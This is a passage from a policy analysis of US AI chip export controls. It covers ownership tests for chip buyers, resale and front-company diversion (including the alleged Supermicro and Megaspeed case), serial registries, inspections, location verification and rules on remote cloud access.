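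Stakes held by owners on different lists counted together, so a 30 percent holder from one list and a 20 percent holder from another were enough for a company to be restricted. The company faced the strictest restrictions that applied to any of its listed owners. *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson, 2025) gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a military end user and 10 percent by a firm on the Entity List. The 10 percent holder's tougher restrictions would apply to the whole company. An exporter that stopped tracing owners after finding the largest shareholder could therefore apply the wrong rule.

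Liability was strict, so an exporter that sold to a covered company without a licence broke the rule even if it did not know who the owners were, although its knowledge would affect the penalty. If an exporter knew that a blacklisted company owned part of the customer but could not determine how much, it had to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. Looking up the customer's name was no longer enough, because the government's screening list omits subsidiaries that were covered only because of who owned them. BIS acknowledged this and pointed exporters to commercial ownership databases, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025).

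The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. In December 2026 the old standard applies again. The National Law Review pointed out when the suspension began that exporters still have to look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its blacklisted parent. The Review also suggested that the administration might end the suspension early if trade relations with China deteriorated, so exporters cannot safely discard the ownership files they built for the rule.

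Reviving the rule would not establish which chip buyers are American. It exempts US companies, even those that a blacklisted company owns outright, and it does not count Chinese owners that are absent from the lists. Its ownership threshold is 50 percent, far above the 10 percent in the bills.

Its treatment of missing information would be more useful. If a priority rule had an ownership test, a buyer that could not establish who owned it might lose its priority, just as an exporter that knew of a blacklisted owner but could not determine the size of its stake had to stop or get permission. That would put the burden of proving ownership on the buyer, which has more influence over its shareholders than a chip seller does. Strict liability for the seller would be harsher, since even a careful seller could be penalized if a customer's investor lied.

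### Listed companies and changing shareholders

Whether a listed company can certify at all depends largely on whether the ownership limit applies to each holder or to all holders combined. S. 3150 applies its limit to each holder ("any entity"), while the AI OVERWATCH Act adds the holdings together. US securities law requires investors with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes and their citizenship or place of organisation. A company can therefore use public filings to check that it meets S. 3150's limit, at least for direct holders, and investigate any fund whose owners are unclear.

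Those filings are not enough to prove that a company meets an aggregate limit. Eleven unrelated Chinese investors with 1 percent each would together hold more than 10 percent, and none would have to file. The company's register also omits most shareholders' names, because their brokers hold the shares through a central depository whose nominee is the registered owner. Many investors tell their brokers not to disclose their names to the company.

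Listed shipping companies and airlines face a similar difficulty, because US law limits their foreign ownership. Under the rules for some of its programmes, the Maritime Administration can infer that citizens own at least 75 percent of a company's shares if holders with US addresses own 95 percent. The inference works because the margin between the two figures is wide, but an address is little evidence of who owns or controls a fund. For some shipping companies, brokers must also keep foreigners' shares separate from citizens' in special accounts at the depository.

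Large airlines keep a separate record of foreign-held stock and suspend voting rights on foreign-held shares above their limit. But suspending votes would not satisfy a limit on beneficial ownership, because the holder would still own the shares. A chip buyer would need a stronger provision, found in some shipping companies' charters, that lets the company refuse a transfer that would break the limit or make the holder sell the excess shares.

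Even then, a listed company could certify its ownership only as of a particular date. It could choose a day each year, collect the depository's and brokers' records for that day, and promise to tell BIS if a new filing or a large trade put it over the limit. BIS would have to allow a short period to correct a breach, because otherwise an outside investor could make the company lose its status by buying shares on the stock exchange.

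### Control without shares

The Shanghai company could influence the Nevada company without owning any of it. It could lend the company $200 million on terms that allow it to demand early repayment, which would give the managers good reason to do what the lender wanted. It could also choose a director or supply the engineers who run the data centre. The shareholder register would not show any of these ties. US officials' accusations about the former Megaspeed executive also concern personal links rather than a shareholding.

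Ownership percentages can mislead about control in a fund. The general partner, which manages the fund, may contribute 1 percent of the money and decide how to vote all the fund's shares, while the limited partners supply the other 99 percent and have almost no say. If the Shanghai company is a limited partner with 60 percent, it owns most of the fund's value but may not control its votes. If it is the general partner with 1 percent, multiplying the stakes gives it 0.15 percent of the Nevada company, and an all-or-nothing ownership test gives it zero, yet it controls the fund's 15 percent block.

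Loan agreements, shareholder agreements, board minutes, and contracts for staff or management can contain evidence of control. A checker should look for rights to appoint directors, veto budgets, replace managers or seize the chips after a missed payment. Such rights, and shared directors, can also have innocent explanations. An American bank would normally want similar security for a loan, and one of the buyer's directors may also sit on a Chinese company's board because the two firms are in the same industry. The Affiliates Rule treated overlapping boards as a reason to investigate, but, as Davis Polk notes, only ownership brought a company under its restrictions.

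An outside audit is the strongest evidence because the auditor can compare these records. If the shareholder register shows that an American founder bought 40 percent of the company, the auditor can check whether the money came from the founder's account or from Shanghai. Payroll records may show that another company employs the engineers. The auditor can also ask the fund's administrator directly to confirm the list of investors, so the Nevada company can't edit it.

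But the auditor usually works for the company it audits, and cannot find every private promise between an owner and an investor. BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by setting the tests and requiring the auditor to report exceptions to BIS as well as to the client. Both Senate bills allow a company to choose self-attestation, but that would give BIS only a more formal version of the signed statement, which is the weakest evidence.

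### Ships, airlines and defence contractors

Federal agencies already verify companies' nationality in three industries. The Jones Act reserves cargo shipping between US ports for ships that Americans own, build and crew. Another law requires Americans to control US airlines. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews foreign ownership at companies that need access to classified information.

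| | Coastal shipping | Airlines | Security clearance for facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | US citizens own at least 75%, at each level of the ownership chain | US citizens own or control at least 75% of voting interests | Companies disclose foreign stakes of 5% or more; no fixed maximum |
| Who must be a US citizen | Chief executive and chairman; foreign directors may not exceed a minority of a quorum | President and at least two-thirds of directors and other managing officers | Senior manager and certain security officials |
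| Main documents | Certified application to the Coast Guard, renewed yearly | Ownership, financing and management records | Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, with supporting records |
| Review time | Mostly depends on the queue for paperwork | Often months for a contested case | Often months, and longer if the company needs safeguards |

The Jones Act process would be the easiest to extend to thousands of chip buyers, because the Coast Guard relies mainly on the owner's certified answers. It also works well for chains of ownership, because it tests each level. If foreigners own 30 percent of a fund, the fund does not count as a citizen, and its whole stake in a buyer counts as foreign. This is much stricter than the Treasury's all-or-nothing test, which takes effect at 50 percent.

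Some foreign shipping groups have used leases to get around the ownership requirement. A 1996 exception let foreign finance companies own ships if they leased them to American operators. The shipping groups owned ships through leasing affiliates, then hired the ships back from the American operator. Congress tightened the exception in 2004. Chip buyers also use leases, so a priority rule would have to specify whether its ownership test applies to the lender that owns the servers, the company that operates them, or both.

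The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts citizenship statements for a registry of about 300,000 civil aircraft. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA generally relied on applicants' own statements that they were eligible to register and did not verify key information.

The Transportation Department examines airlines much more closely, because the law sets citizenship requirements for their managers and voting shareholders and also requires that US citizens have "actual control". Virgin America applied to fly in December 2005. The British Virgin Group held no more than a quarter of the votes, but it also provided loans, licensed its brand to the airline and helped to choose the chief executive. The department tentatively rejected the application a year later. It gave final approval in May 2007, after the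 airline had changed its financing and board and agreed to replace the chief executive. The review found influence that a shareholder register cannot show, but it took 17 months for one company.

DCSA's method falls between these two. It oversees more than 10,000 cleared facilities, so it starts with a standard form on which companies must disclose foreign shareholders, directors, debts and contracts, as well as heavy dependence on foreign revenue and large blocks of shares held in nominees' names. A foreign stake does not automatically disqualify a company, because the agency can accept safeguards. These include a board resolution that keeps a minority investor away from classified work or, for a foreign parent, a trust in which American citizens hold the parent's voting rights.

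The form depends on companies reporting changes promptly. In 2005 GAO found that some contractors had waited several months to report foreign business transactions. One company under foreign ownership appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before safeguards were in place.

DCSA's form would probably work best as a first step for chip buyers. It covers control as well as ownership, and most of its questions need little change. For small orders, BIS could accept the answers after comparing them with incorporation and securities filings. It could require an audit for larger orders, and reserve a review like Virgin America's for buyers with large Chinese loans or unexplained investors. A size threshold would have to count related companies' orders together, or a buyer could split a large order among subsidiaries.

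Any review would also have to finish before chips were offered for sale. A company that started tracing its shareholders only when a seller published its notice could easily miss S. 3150's deadline for requests. If Congress added an ownership test to the right of first refusal, BIS would need to approve buyers in advance, renew the approval every year, and let sellers check it when they received a request.

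## Resale and front companies: what happens after delivery

Approving buyers in advance would establish who owned a company when it bought its chips, but the company could resell the chips a week later. A sale between two companies inside the United States is not an export, so it normally needs no licence, and the new owner may be a company that would not have been approved.

S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, does not require a buyer to keep chips that it claimed ahead of a foreign customer. Only companies with the proposed trusted status would have to keep ownership of their chips, and that condition applies to chips they run abroad. Existing export law prohibits a company from selling a chip, even within the United States, if it knows that the buyer will export it illegally. Ignoring obvious warning signs counts as knowledge, but a resale at a normal price to a registered American company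 may show no such signs.

### One server, four sales

Suppose a server maker in California builds a server with eight H200s and sells it to a distributor in Illinois. The distributor sells it to a data-centre operator in Texas, which had priority over a buyer in Shenzhen. Six months later, the operator sells the server to a broker in Nevada, which sells it to a company in Malaysia.

| Sale | What the seller normally knows | What the seller must record |
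|---|---|---|
| Server maker to distributor | Who the distributor is; the Texas operator's name only if the distributor passes it on | Ordinary business accounts |
| Distributor to Texas operator | Who the operator is and where to deliver | Ordinary business accounts |
| Texas operator to Nevada broker | Whatever the broker says about itself | Ordinary business accounts |
| Nevada broker to Malaysian company | Who the foreign buyer is and what it says it will do | An export filing that names the recipient, any licence papers, and records kept for five years |

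The server maker probably keeps the machine's serial number for warranty claims, but the Texas operator has no duty to tell anyone it has sold the machine. The government first learns of the resale from the broker's export filing, if the broker makes one.

The missing information also affects the January 2026 rule, which caps exports to China at half of a product's US shipments. The chip's designer knows only that the machine was sent to Texas, so it would still count those eight H200s as US shipments when it applied to sell more to China.

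### When both sales are legal

A priority rule is easier to evade than an export ban because the first sale and the resale can both be lawful. Someone who evades an export ban has to break the law at some point, usually by moving a chip to a restricted buyer without a licence. Investigators can ask where the chip is and whether anyone had permission to send it there.

Even if Congress closed the gap that lets a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary claim priority, the subsidiary could buy the chips from the Texas operator after the operator had claimed them, then install them in Virginia. Neither the original sale nor the resale needs a licence. Unless the operator had promised to keep the chips, neither company would have lied, yet the Chinese group would have the use of chips allocated to another buyer under the rule. BIS would need evidence that the two companies had agreed on the resale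 before the operator requested the chips to call this evasion.

Speculators could defeat the purpose of the rule without selling to foreign buyers. If a seller charges $30,000 for a chip that fetches $38,000 on the open market, a US company that uses its priority to buy 1,000 chips and resells them immediately makes $8 million before other costs. Even if the chips stay with US companies, a start-up that could not buy them from the original seller has to pay the speculator's higher price.

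S. 3150 deals with a resale to China better than the January rule does. The bill requires anyone applying for an export licence to offer the chips to US persons first, so the Nevada broker would have to publish a notice. Under the January rule, if the broker has no American customers waiting for chips, it can truthfully certify that the export will not delay its American customers' orders.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed case

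Diversion means moving chips to a buyer or place other than the one declared. The largest public case of alleged diversion concerns an export ban. If the allegations are true, it shows how many chips a determined group can divert despite checks by the seller, its auditors and the government.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, many of the servers were assembled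 in the United States, and Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

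On 8 December, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and linked the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Shao is a Chinese citizen who owns several companies, including one that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that prosecutors allege Shao arranged shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his companies as a front to hide whom his orders were for. They also allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

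Supermicro had stopped dealing with Megaspeed by then. Prosecutors say Sun then told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's compliance checks, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). They say Liaw responded by asking Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025. A month later, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), Liaw texted Shao that Supermicro was starting to accept orders for servers with Nvidia chips, and asked him to order 256 quickly.

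| Check | How the defendants allegedly got round it |
|---|---|
| Supermicro asked who would use the servers | False papers named Company-1 as the end user |
| Supermicro blocked Megaspeed as a customer | Shao's companies hid whom his orders were for, and Liaw looked for a Japanese company to place another |
| Compliance staff put holds on Company-1's shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Liaw pressed staff to hurry their reviews |
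| Auditors asked whether Company-1 had room for the servers | False leases showed data-centre space that it did not have |
| Supermicro audited Company-1's stock, including in August 2025 | Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, and the group set out thousands of non-working replica servers |
| The Commerce Department inspected in December 2025 | Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas |

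Prosecutors describe the last of these as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not claim it succeeded. Surveillance cameras had recorded the two brokers at work.

Most of this remains unproved. Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export-control law, but his plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. According to The Straits Times, the company says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems for complying with US export rules. Supermicro, also uncharged, blames "three rogue individuals". The week before the new charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips. He promised to establish whether it had.

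The amount diverted is also uncertain. The March statement puts Company-1's purchases at $2.5 billion, but alleges a specific diverted sum only for those few weeks in spring 2025. Later news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as part of the scheme. The public statements also don't specify how much of it was for Megaspeed, or whether the Japanese company ever placed its order.

Because the alleged front companies were abroad, their orders would not have counted as American under a priority rule. A front company in Texas would undermine such a rule more, because it could buy from Supermicro without an export licence and its false orders would take priority over those of real foreign customers. Each H200 it bought would also raise the limit on legal exports to China, even after the chip had left the country.

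### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because such estimates depend heavily on the cases that reporters and investigators have found and on a judgement of how many they missed.

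Larger figures in circulation measure other things. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who think more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia designed such chips to comply with the export rules of the time and sold many of them to China openly, so the figure should not be read as a count of smuggled chips. CSIS also cites an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC made those chips to order, so they were not resold American products. The unnamed industry source who spoke of hundreds of thousands of chips was describing purchases by Chinese companies' foreign units, which may have bought in their own names.

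The Supermicro charges allow a rough calculation. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, then:

$510 million ÷ $500,000 to $300,000 ≈ 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips

At the same prices, Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases would equal 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If all its servers went to China and the think tank's median is about right, the upper figure would be a large share of a typical year's smuggling. An FBI official's statement that the defendants diverted "hundreds of servers" is hard to reconcile with either sum, unless many of the servers cost far more than assumed here.

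By June 2026, witnesses before Congress were assuming the total was large. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US technology had reached China. That judgement rests on the same incomplete set of cases.

### Contracts and signed statements

The cheapest remedy is for sellers to forbid resale in their contracts, or to allow it only with their consent. A priority rule could require such a clause for chips that a buyer claims ahead of a foreign customer. A resale ban of 12 or 18 months would remove most of speculators' profit, since chips lose value as newer ones appear, without affecting the ordinary second-hand market. The ban would need exceptions for companies that go bankrupt and for lenders that seize chips after a missed payment.

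A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the Texas operator breaks its promise, the seller can sue the operator but would struggle to recover the machine from a broker that bought it in good faith. Patents would not help, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 2017 case about printer cartridges that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product. The seller also has little reason to sue a good customer over a resale that cost it nothing. The clause would work better if BIS could enforce it too, for example by refusing priority to a buyer that had broken it.

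End-use statements, in which the buyer declares who will use the chips and where, have a similar weakness. They don't reveal whether the buyer is lying, and Company-1 allegedly supplied false ones for about two years. But a signed statement makes a lie easier to prosecute once someone discovers it, and some otherwise lawful resales would breach it. If the Texas operator had declared that it would run the chips itself for a year, selling them to the Delaware subsidiary after a month would be evidence that the declaration was false. The statement would need to cover resale as well as use, and require the buyer to report a change of plan.

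### A register of serial numbers

Car owners in most countries have to report a sale to a public registry. A chip registry could work the same way. The maker would enter each chip's serial number and first owner, and anyone who resold the chip would enter the new owner. The Nevada broker's purchase would then appear beside the Texas operator's claim to priority, and BIS could check the broker against whatever ownership test Congress chose.

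This is the only remedy that directly tracks owners, and most priority rules depend on who the owner is. The chip register could be smaller than the federal aircraft registry. The 400,000 H200s in the earlier example would fit in 50,000 eight-chip servers, about a sixth of the number of aircraft registered. But if BIS accepted owners' statements without checking them, the chip register would have the same weakness as the aircraft registry.

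The allegations about the hair dryer show why the register should not rely on stickers. A modern AI chip can prove its identity by signing a message with a secret key held in its hardware. Makers could encourage registration by providing warranty repairs and software updates only to a chip's registered owner. A company that had smuggled its chips might manage without the warranty, but an American buyer that had neglected the paperwork would probably register.

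A register would still not show a sale of the company that owns the chips. If the Delaware subsidiary's parent bought the Texas operator outright, the registered owner would not change. Owners would have to register their ultimate parent and report when it changes.

### Inspections that a replica cannot pass

An inspector who counts boxes can be fooled by boxes. One who picks servers at random, switches them on and has each chip sign a message cannot be fooled by non-working replicas, and does not need to test them all. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector tests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is about:

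1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one server in ten is a replica, testing 30 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one replica. If nearly all are replicas, as prosecutors say of Company-1's warehouse, testing two or three would be enough.

Surprise matters as much as the test itself. The brokers allegedly had time to unbox, relabel and repack the replicas before the Commerce Department's visit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that Congress's main proposal for checking chips abroad refers to "periodic" audits but does not require random or short-notice ones. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors use surprise to prevent this kind of preparation.

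Checking a buyer's electricity supply is a cheaper first step. An eight-chip server uses roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a thousand servers need about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. A buyer can forge a lease more easily than it can persuade the local power company to confirm a supply it never provided. A low bill would not prove diversion, since large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, according to CSIS, but inspectors could use it to decide which sites to visit first.

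Inspections are less useful against lawful resale. An inspector who finds the Texas operator's servers missing learns that the operator sold or moved them, which S. 3150 allows.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark server confirms the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The signal has covered the distance twice, so:

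maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, since the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the full speed of light, which is about 50% faster than a signal in fibre, it would take more than 17 milliseconds.

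According to CSIS, critics warn that smugglers could deceive a location verification system with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. Delays are a serious problem for systems that calculate a chip's exact position from several servers, but they don't help a smuggler prove that a chip is nearby, because a delay can only make it appear farther away. A proxy in Singapore could answer quickly, but it couldn't sign the message without the chip's key. The more serious threat is that someone extracts the key and installs it in another device. CSIS notes that the first draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify location if the protected part of the chip failed.

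A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because the network may be busy or the route indirect. A chip may also fail to reply because its data centre keeps machines off the internet for security or is holding the chip in reserve. BIS could treat slow or missing replies as reasons to inspect rather than as evidence of a crime. In the Supermicro case, it would have been hard to explain why none of the thousands of new servers supposedly in Southeast Asia ever replied quickly from there.

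Locating a chip precisely depends on having landmark servers nearby. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the city within about a millisecond to prove which country it was in. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to update the chips' built-in software. By comparison, designing a leading chip costs $500 million or more. The network did not exist when CSIS wrote in 2025, and CSIS thought building it would take considerable international coordination.

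### The Chip Security Act

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have required sellers to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), which supported the bill, argued that BIS could not keep up with diversion unless technology helped companies detect and report it.

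The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose timed signals or periodic audits at the customer's site, among other methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. If Commerce chose attestations, a company like Company-1 might satisfy the law by submitting another false document.

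The industry disputes whether the stronger options would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Nvidia's development of its own monitoring technology, Fleet Intelligence, fits his account better than it fits the association's position.

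AIAIAI.FYI reported that the defence bill House leaders published on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was expected to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes. How strict the tracking duties are depends on how much of the March wording survived. Negotiators appear to have changed the AI OVERWATCH Act before adding it to the same bill, so they may also have changed the Chip Security Act's deadline or its list of acceptable methods.

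The March text covers only chips sent to, or moved within, a foreign country, which is its most important limit for a priority rule. The Texas operator's servers would not need a security mechanism, so they could be smuggled abroad without one. Chip designers could close this gap by putting the location software on every data-centre chip they make, which may be simpler than keeping two versions. Commerce could then use the software to check whether a chip sold in Texas was still in the United States.

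Location verification would make the January rule's cap much easier to enforce. If 400,000 H200s went to American buyers and only 300,000 could still be confirmed as being in the country, BIS would know which 100,000 to ask about before it approved more exports to China. But it would not know who owned the other 300,000. A server confirmed to be in Virginia may belong to the company that claimed it, to a speculator, or to the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group. CSIS makes a similar point about use: a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or by a Chinese military contractor. A June amendment from Representative Bill Huizenga, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have had officials look for ways to verify whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. Illegal access is harder to detect, because a customer can rent a chip without moving or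 buying it.

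## Cloud rental: when the buyer is American and the user is not

A cloud company in Texas can claim 10,000 chips ahead of a buyer in Shenzhen, install them outside Dallas, and then rent them to that same buyer. Because the company has not sold or moved the chips, it would not violate a resale ban or fail a location check. It still gets priority under S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, and its chips still count as US end use under the January 2026 rule, because neither test depends on who uses the chips.

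American companies that rent chips, as many start-ups do, face the reverse problem when their provider is foreign. A Boston start-up that rents from a Norwegian company's data centre in Oslo gains nothing directly from the right of first refusal, because its provider is not a US person. If it rents from a Chinese-owned provider in Malaysia, priority could leave it worse off, since that provider would lose chips to American buyers who may charge more to rent them out.

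### Counting 10,000 rented chips

Suppose the Texas provider rents out all 10,000 chips around the clock, and foreign customers take 40 percent of the hours. US customers then get about 52.6 million of the 87.6 million chip-hours available each year, equivalent to 6,000 chips running full time. Suppose also that a sixth of the US customers' hours go to American subsidiaries of foreign groups.

| Way of counting | US gain, in full-time chips |
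|---|---|
| The buyer is a US person | 10,000 |
| The chips run in the United States | 10,000 |
| Hours rented to US-registered customers | 6,000 |
| The same, without foreign groups' US subsidiaries | 5,000 |
| Extra hours for US-registered customers, if the losing buyer would have rented them none | 6,000 |
| Extra hours for US-registered customers, if the losing buyer would have rented them 20 percent | 4,000 |

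The last two rows come closest to what priority achieved, but they depend on what the buyer who didn't get the chips would have done with them. The third row is the most practical for a regulator, because a provider's billing records already contain most of the information the regulator needs.

If the chips are H200s, the 50 percent cap makes the result worse. The 10,000 chips in Texas allow sellers to export another 5,000 to China. If all the foreign customers are Chinese, Chinese users end up with the equivalent of 9,000 chips and US users with 6,000.

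Congress could require a provider to rent the chips it claims only to US users, but a provider with other chips could easily get around this. Suppose it already had 10,000 similar chips and the same mix of customers. It could comply by moving US customers onto the new chips and foreign customers onto the old ones, and foreign customers would still have 40 percent of the fleet. A limit on foreign use therefore has to cover all of a provider's comparable chips.

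A regulator would also have to decide which user to count. An AI company in San Francisco may rent chips in Texas to answer questions from people in Jakarta. Counting the company that rents the chips is the sensible choice, because that company decides how the chips are used, and few cloud providers could trace the people who use their customers' products.

### Whether remote access counts as an export

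BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The customer sends in data and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is. But downloading controlled software can be an export, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns that Americans who support certain foreign activities may need a licence of their own.

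The November 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gets around the 2009 opinion by regulating the chip instead of the rental. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that a data centre will use it to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that the headquarters test covers, such as Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million:

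12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H200s to a Shenzhen company, it needs a licence at that point, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

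It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. The rule's preamble refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If it applies separately, a data centre could rent 700 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. If it applies to the total, the data centre would need a licence when it took on the second company. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, which fits the combined reading better.

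The threshold is based on how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long it uses them. A customer that rents 1,400 H200s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it despite getting 26 times as many chip-hours. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. An H200 computes at about the same speed, so a customer with 750 of them could repeat that run in about five months and stay under the threshold.

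The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because BIS considers them less of a threat. A data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, because the customer could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

None of this affects the Texas provider, because its chips never left the United States and the export rules use "in-country transfer" only for changes within a foreign country. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's target as computing through data centres in third countries. Rogelberg (2026) reported on 9 December, in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, that the Commerce Department had let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United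 States under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

A Shenzhen company that wants to use 1,000 H200s therefore faces a licence requirement in Johor but not in Dallas. That gives it a reason to rent from the US providers that a priority rule would put first in the queue.

### Remote users under the January 2026 rule

The January rule sets more detailed duties on remote access, but only for chips that a seller exports to China or Macau. The seller must describe the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) checks to BIS. It must also list any intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Finally, it must confirm that the recipient will not give remote access to military users or blacklisted companies.

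If the recipient rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that the recipient will not give barred users access to any algorithm trained on the chips, and will not transfer model weights trained on them to a user that the licence application did not disclose, or without permission from BIS. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips.

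A seller in California will mostly have to rely on the recipient's answers, and the rule allows this. The list of users is also a forecast, because a cloud provider's customers change every month. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that US officials can audit such promises effectively once the chips are in China. Copying is particularly hard to detect, since someone can carry a file of model weights out on a portable drive without moving any chips.

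### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a broader fix since 2024. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and penalize violations, as it already can for exports. BIS would still have to choose which chips, customers and uses to control, because the bill itself would not ban any rentals.

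The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access to an item by a "foreign person" over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location. The item must be subject to US jurisdiction, as chips in Texas are, so BIS could regulate the Texas provider's rentals for the first time.

The term "foreign person" leaves a gap, however. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act, which does not treat a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary as a foreign person. If the subsidiary rents the chips and its own staff in Virginia use them, the definition does not apply. It should apply if engineers at the parent company in Shenzhen log in through the subsidiary's account, but the provider would have to notice this. Defining the user by the headquarters of its ultimate parent, as the November rule does, would close most of the gap.

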